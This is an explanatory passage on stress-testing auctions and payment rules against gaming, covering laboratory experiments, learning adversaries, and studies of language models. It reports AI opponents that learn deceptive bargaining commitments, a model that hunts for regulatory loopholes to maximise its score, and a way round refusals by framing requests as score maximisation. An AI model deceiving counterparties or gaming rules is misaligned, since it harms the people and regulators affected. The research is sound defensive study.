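| Rules | Students per session | Units bought, out of 7 | Price, as a share of the competitive price |
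|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 12 | 7.0 | 104% |
| Median price, binding bids | 12 | 7.0 | 89% |
| Standard price, winners may withdraw | 12 | 5.8 | 84% |
| Medicare's rules, first series | 12 | 4.2 | 70% |
| Medicare's rules, second series | 12 | 2.2 | 35% |
| Medicare's rules | 16 | 1.7 | 33% |
| Medicare's rules with a fee for bidding | 16 | 3.8 | 60% |

In the 138 rounds under Medicare's rules without a fee, the buyer got all seven units three times and got nothing in one round out of five. About a fifth of all bids were at or near the minimum, mostly from students with high costs. At Caltech the share of these low bids rose from 12% in the first series to 26% in the second. Experience may not be the only reason for the rise, since between the two series the students played a version in which they could see each other's costs and bids.

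Each of the two rules does harm on its own. When winners could withdraw, low bids appeared even with the standard price. When bids were binding but the price was the median, the buyer got its seven units cheaply, but some students had to sell at a loss. Real suppliers would presumably stop taking part, an option the students didn't have.

It is less clear why anyone makes these very low bids. Merlob and colleagues point out that a supplier can do at least as well by bidding above cost and withdrawing if the price is too low. They wondered whether some students wanted to hurt the others, so they charged a fee for bidding. The low bids disappeared, and students with high costs stayed out. This suggests that students had bid low because it was free, although only one session tested Medicare's rules with the fee. Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman offer a model in which very low bids are rational,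 and note that many bidders made such bids in the actual Medicare auctions.

The government has since changed both rules. A 2015 law required bidders to put up a bond, according to CMS's *Supporting Statement Part A*. The bond is usually $50,000 for each area. In 2026 CMS proposed doubling it in competitions for items that suppliers deliver remotely, to deter "disingenuous bids". Bidders must also be able to document how their bids cover their costs, according to Foley & Lardner's *DMEPOS Competitive Bidding Structures* (2026).

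CMS replaced the median price with the highest winning bid, so no winner had to accept less than it bid. A rule published in December 2025 partly reversed this. According to CMS's *Durable Medical Equipment Prosthetics Orthotics Supplies Competitive Bidding Program Updates*, the price is now the 75th percentile of the winning bids, so about a quarter of the winners will again receive less than they bid. This is still safer than the median, because with seven winners, about six would have to bid the minimum to push the price to the floor, compared with four under the median. CMS planned to open bidding under the new rule in late summer or early autumn 2026.

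### Testing for collusion before launch

Plott and his students tested Medicare's auction after it had begun, but a group of northeastern American states commissioned experiments before they sold power plants permits for carbon dioxide emissions. The states received the researchers' final report in October 2007, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment (2008), and the first auction took place in September 2008.

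The states had reason to worry about collusion. The same companies would meet every quarter, their costs would change little between auctions, and a company that failed to win permits could buy them from others afterwards. In *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009), 324 University of Virginia students played the part of power companies. Half needed one permit to run each unit of capacity, like gas plants, and half needed two, like coal plants. Burtraw and colleagues compared three kinds of auction:

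- a sealed-bid auction in which winners pay their own bids,
- a sealed-bid auction in which every winner pays the highest losing bid,
- a "clock" auction, in which the price rises in steps and bidders state how many permits they want at each step, until they want no more than are for sale.

Under simple competitive conditions, the three auctions performed about equally well. The researchers then made collusion easier by using fewer bidders, running more auctions in a row, keeping costs stable, and letting students save permits for later and resell them. In another series, students could also make plans in a chat room. With or without the chat room, the clock auction raised less money than either sealed-bid auction.

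To collude in a clock auction, bidders have to agree only on quantities, and they can see after each step whether the others are cooperating. Burtraw and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which three bidders, who could each use three items, competed for six. If each bidder asks for only two at the start, demand equals supply and the clock stops at the lowest price. Revenue in that experiment averaged 40 with the clock, compared with 151 when winners paid their own sealed bids. The states chose a sealed-bid auction in which all winners pay the same price.

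The clock auction could easily have passed if the tests had stopped after the first series. To test whether an auction resists collusion, a designer has to give participants the means to collude.

### What a laboratory can miss

A bad result in the laboratory is more informative than a good one. If students find a way to break an auction within an hour for a few dollars, professionals probably will too, but professionals may also find a way that students missed, because they have months to look and far more to gain. A student in the emissions experiment earned about $30 in total, and a Caltech student earned $1 for a profit of 300 points in the Medicare experiment, while Enron's traders in California stood to make millions.

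Real participants can also be more restrained than students. An equipment supplier may worry about its reputation or about losing Medicare's business, but students in a ninety-minute session have neither concern. Merlob and colleagues reply that anyone who doubts their evidence should explain why behaviour so clear in the laboratory would disappear outside it. The low bids in the real Medicare auctions support them on this point.

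Even with more time and higher stakes, an experiment would not reveal a deviation that its rules exclude. Each student in the Medicare experiment had one unit to sell, so nobody could withhold one unit to raise the price of another. The students who bought emission permits could plot in a chat room, but they couldn't place a side bet on the auction price.

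## Testing a design with simulated and learning adversaries

The students who broke Medicare's equipment auction had an hour and a half to play and a few dollars at stake. A computer program can play the same auction thousands of times overnight. A learning adversary is a program that searches by trial and error for the most profitable actions under a given set of rules. It learns from the profit it makes, so nobody has to tell it what to try or how the rules could fail, and it can find deviations that a person checking the rules by hand would miss.

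### How the search works

1. Write the payment rule into a simulator that works out what each action earns, and hold the rule fixed.
2. Let the adversary try many actions.
3. Score each action by its profit alone.
4. Keep the best-paid actions, vary them slightly and try again.
5. When profit stops rising, find out why the best action pays, change the rule and repeat the search.

Suppose an adversary program controls a factory in the city that pays £300 for each megawatt-hour by which a factory's use on a peak day falls below its average over the previous four days. The program makes small random changes to the factory's use on all five days. If it raises use on one of the first four days by 1 megawatt-hour, the electricity costs £50 but the payment rises by £75, a quarter of £300, so the program keeps the increase. After many such changes, the factory is wasting as much electricity as it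 can on all four days. The city can then switch to a longer average and run the search again.

This adversary would never move work to another factory, because its simulator contains only one. It would also miss that a wasteful day can count towards two peaks, unless the simulation runs long enough to include both peaks.

The search can also pick an action that scored highest partly by luck, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Testers should therefore run the best-scoring action in fresh rounds before relying on its score.

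Economists were using learning programs long before language models. In 2001 Derek Bunn and Fernando Oliveira published a simulation of the new electricity market in England and Wales. They modelled individual power stations, and the simulated companies learned by trial and error what prices to offer. The simulation indicated likely prices and strategies before the market opened that March.

The AI Economist, a project presented in 2020 by researchers at the software company Salesforce, applied the idea to tax. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a second learning program set their tax rates. Some workers learned to shift income between tax periods without being programmed to. This can reduce their total tax when the rate falls as income rises. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 of income and 20% above that, a worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays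 80 in total. One who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60.

### Paying people to game a phone app

In a simulation, the programmer decides how hard it is for a worker to shift income. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how hard gaming is for real people. Digital lenders in Kenya and elsewhere use records of phone use to decide how much to lend, and borrowers learn which habits raise their limit. The economists built an app that imitated these lenders, and paid people in Nairobi to game it. A 2020 version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, reports 1,557 participants.

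They first measured how easily people could change each habit. Every week the app offered randomly chosen rewards, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent after 6 pm, up to 1,000 shillings (about $10).

Their model assumes that small changes are easy and large ones increasingly hard. Suppose a rule pays b shillings for each extra call, and making d extra calls is ½cd² shillings' worth of trouble. A person then gains most by making b/c extra calls, which raises their payment by b²/c. At 10 shillings a call, someone with c = 5 makes two extra calls and collects 20 shillings, while someone with c = 1 makes ten and collects 100. If c were the same for everyone, the rule could subtract the same amount from every payment and stay accurate. Because c differs, the rule can't separate people who are good at gaming from the people it is meant to reward.

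Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate in their online appendix that a given reward per action would change the number of texts people send about 14 times as much as the number of calls they make. A rule designed to account for gaming should therefore rely less on texts, even if texts predict income well in the original data.

In the second stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that, for example, they had a high income or were intelligent. The economists randomly assigned them to a standard statistical rule or to one designed to account for gaming. Some people also saw the exact formula, with sliders that showed how much they would earn with different habits.

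Disclosing the formula reduced the standard rule's performance by 23% and the gaming-aware rule's by 9.3%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 11% to 35% and 1% to 18%. An earlier draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), reported 17% and 6%. The gaming-aware rule did better in both versions, but the size of its advantage is less certain. The economists chose what to predict partly by looking for cases in which the two rules differed, so the advantage may be smaller for a typical payment rule.

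A designer who can't afford such an experiment might simply ask people how hard each habit would be to change. Björkegren and colleagues tried this with online survey workers and experts. The answers implied that calls were only about 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, instead of 14 times. Even so, the rough guesses may be good enough for some purposes. For a rule that guesses income and discloses its formula, the model predicts these typical errors:

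| How the designer allows for gaming | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | $3.88 |
| Uses the survey answers | $3.64 |
| Uses the measured costs | $3.59 |

For intelligence, the three predicted errors were almost identical.

### Why repeated repairs may not settle down

Many companies keep their rule secret and refit it to new data whenever people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this process in an example chosen to show how it can fail. In the example, the most useful predictor is also the easiest to fake, and some people are ten times better at faking than others.

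| Rule | Squared error if nobody games it | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Refitted once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Refitted three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Refitted 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Refitted 1,000 times | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Built to expect gaming | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Built to expect gaming, with costs misjudged | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The gaming-aware rule immediately achieved what refitting on all the data from earlier rounds only approached after a thousand rounds. When each refit used only the latest round, the process kept alternating between two kinds of rule. Misjudging the costs made the gaming-aware rule several times less accurate, though still far better than the standard one.

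The middle column shows each rule's error on data from before anyone had a reason to game it. On that data, the rule that performs best under gaming has an error more than 30 times that of the rule that performs worst, so a modeller who chose between them by backtesting would pick the wrong one.

### Bargaining against a language model

The Kenyan method needs a formula that the designer can analyse. A language model negotiating for a user may decide what to pay or accept, and the designer then has no such formula. An adversary can still search for whatever earns the most.

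Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, tested six language models this way. In their main game, two players bargain over 100 units. Each has a private cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 units of profit to share, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The opponent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the search changed only its written instructions. In each round, a program produced variations on the best instructions so far, ran several games with each and kept those with the highest average profit. The program had no list of known tricks and no judge to label a tactic as an attack. The researchers then ran 20 new games with the original instructions and 20 with the winning ones.

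| Model being tested | Opponent's mean profit before the search | Opponent's mean profit after the search | Tested model's mean profit after the search | Tested model's mean profit with warnings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
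| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

Before the search, the opponent took about half of the 40 units. After it, every model the opponent faced lost money on average and would have done better to refuse every deal. A designer who had tested these models only against the original opponent would have concluded that they bargained well.

GPT-5.2 lost more than Kimi-K2, even though it looks the most resistant when judged only by the opponent's profit. The two players' profits add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that GPT-5.2 refused about a third of the deals and lost around 20 units on each one it accepted.

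Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in an auction, a sale between a buyer and a seller, and a game in which two players share the cost of a public project. The opponents learned to probe for information and make deceptive commitments without being instructed to.

To repair the weaknesses, the researchers collected the most damaging games, had each model summarise its mistakes as a few short rules, and added those rules to its instructions. Every model then made a profit against the same opponent, although none came close to the 20 units it would have received from an even split. The test was lenient because the opponent couldn't look for a way round the new rules. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most of the repaired models also held up against an opponent that had searched again, while a minority needed further rounds.

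### Searching written rules for loopholes

Many payment rules are pages of legal text. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) turned 72 sets of rules into simulations. They based 32 on real regulations, removing the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They invented another 20, then moved those to fictional worlds to make the last 20.

A language model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans to maximize its score. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. A second language model translated each plan into actions and calculated the result. Training then made high-scoring plans more likely, and each successful loophole led to a patch that applied to later plans.

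The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. Liu and colleagues compared it with three methods that generate as many plans without changing the model itself:

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write many plans at once | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Ask again after each patch | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Combine and vary the best prompts | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
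| Train on profit | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Training helped on the real regulations, but having the model write many plans at once did nearly as well without any learning. Some of these loopholes were probably already in the model's training data, since news reports and policy documents had described them. On the invented rules, where the answers couldn't have been in that data, training did no better than the best alternative, and in the fictional worlds it did worse than two of the three alternatives.

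One result suggests that the model learned something more general. After training only on the real regulations, its best version found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the invented or fictional rules. The true advantage is probably smaller, because the best of several versions tends to be one that scored well partly by luck.

About 13% of the distinct strategies that training produced for the real regulations matched no known amendment. Some may be new loopholes, and others may not work outside the simulator. Liu and colleagues say experts would have to check them before anyone acted on them.

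In five of the real rule systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100, and the model kept finding new loopholes despite the patches, between 12 and 65 in each system. Many patches banned the wording of a strategy but left the incentive for it in place. The best scores mostly came early, though, and in the last round no plan got past the accumulated patches in four of the five systems. The patches may have been working by then, or they may have become strict enough to block honest plans too. Raising the simulated penalties to 20 times their original size delayed the first discovery but barely reduced the number of historical loopholes the model found.

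### Firms that learn where the limit is

Some governments want to publish regulations as computer code, so that companies can check automatically whether they comply. The same code would show companies exactly how far they can go without breaking the rules. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates markets of 80 firms that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn from their own profits and copy successful competitors.

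| Rules | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable, with limit and audits adjusted over time | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| The same, with anti-gaming measures | 38.0% | 0.177 |

The anti-gaming measures made audits less predictable and let the regulator step in when it saw signs of harm, even if a firm was within the limit. They didn't require more audits on average. The harm check mattered more than the randomness. In a smaller set of runs, removing the harm check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness raised it only to 0.179.

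The simulation shows that clearer rules could encourage firms to stay close to the limit, but not whether real firms would. All the numbers in the model are invented, and it assumes that firms copy each other more readily when rules are machine-readable, which makes this result more likely.

An earlier version of the simulator produced a false alarm, because measuring firms' conduct more precisely could make them appear to cluster near the limit even if they had hardly changed what they did. The final version therefore counts actual and measured conduct separately. From the first row of the table to the second, the share of firms measured just inside the limit rises by 12 percentage points, but the share actually there rises by only 4.

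### The simulator's own assumptions

A simulator is itself a model, so an adversary can exploit its errors as well as flaws in the rule being tested. An action that is profitable only because of a programming error wastes the designer's time but is fairly easy to recognise. Leaving a realistic action out of the simulator is more dangerous, because the results give no sign that it is missing.

Scripted attackers are a common source of such omissions. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to hold a fixed value. It gives less weight to traders who behave suspiciously, for instance by acting in step with each other or against their stated beliefs. In 1,200 simulated crises, it reduced the largest departure from the fixed value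 by 57%. But the attackers in the main tests followed set patterns, so they couldn't search for behaviour that passes as trustworthy, as an attacker that learned from its profits could.

Simulated participants can also be better at gaming a rule than real ones. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, criticise the usual assumption that everyone knows the rule perfectly and games it whenever they gain by it. Suppose a loan is worth $100 to each applicant, raising a credit score by one point costs $10, and a lender wants to accept people whose true score is at least 620. If everyone games perfectly, an applicant with a true score of 610 can just reach 620, so the lender raises its cutoff to 630. Applicants with true scores between 620 and 630 must then spend up to $100 to get a loan they already qualified for, and the lender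 rejects those who don't know how to game the score.

If people behaved this way, credit scores would pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that American scores from 2003 show no such jump at lenders' 620 cutoff. They propose assuming that people aim at a slightly wrong version of the rule, which leads to less extreme cutoffs. Assuming perfect gaming is still useful for finding weaknesses, but a final rule based on that assumption may place a heavy burden on honest people.

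### When the search finds nothing

As in the laboratory, a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a profitable deviation. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that a draft rule contains one loophole, and runs a search that would find it 61% of the time, the rate Liu and colleagues report for real regulations. If the search comes back empty, the chance that the loophole exists falls only to

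0.5 × 0.39 / (0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5) = 28%.

Even that is optimistic, because the 61% is for loopholes that people had already found and described. But Liu and colleagues used a fairly small language model, and a stronger one might find loopholes that it missed.

### Who else can run the search

Anyone who can read a rule can build a simulator of it and look for ways to profit. Safeguards on language models may not prevent this. A model often refused when Liu and colleagues asked it outright for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise its score under the same rules. When asked to review the loopholes it had found in training, it identified only 37% of them as exploitative. The researchers withheld the detailed strategies for this reason.

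The designer moves first and can search a draft rule for gaps and change it before any money depends on it. Once the rule is in force, exploiters can learn from the real market instead of a simulation, and they need to find only one gap the designer missed.

Agents who search with a trading algorithm, like those that run British batteries, may not know they have found a gap between the model and reality. An investigator would then find no email like the one in which an Enron employee asked colleagues to keep a profitable route secret.
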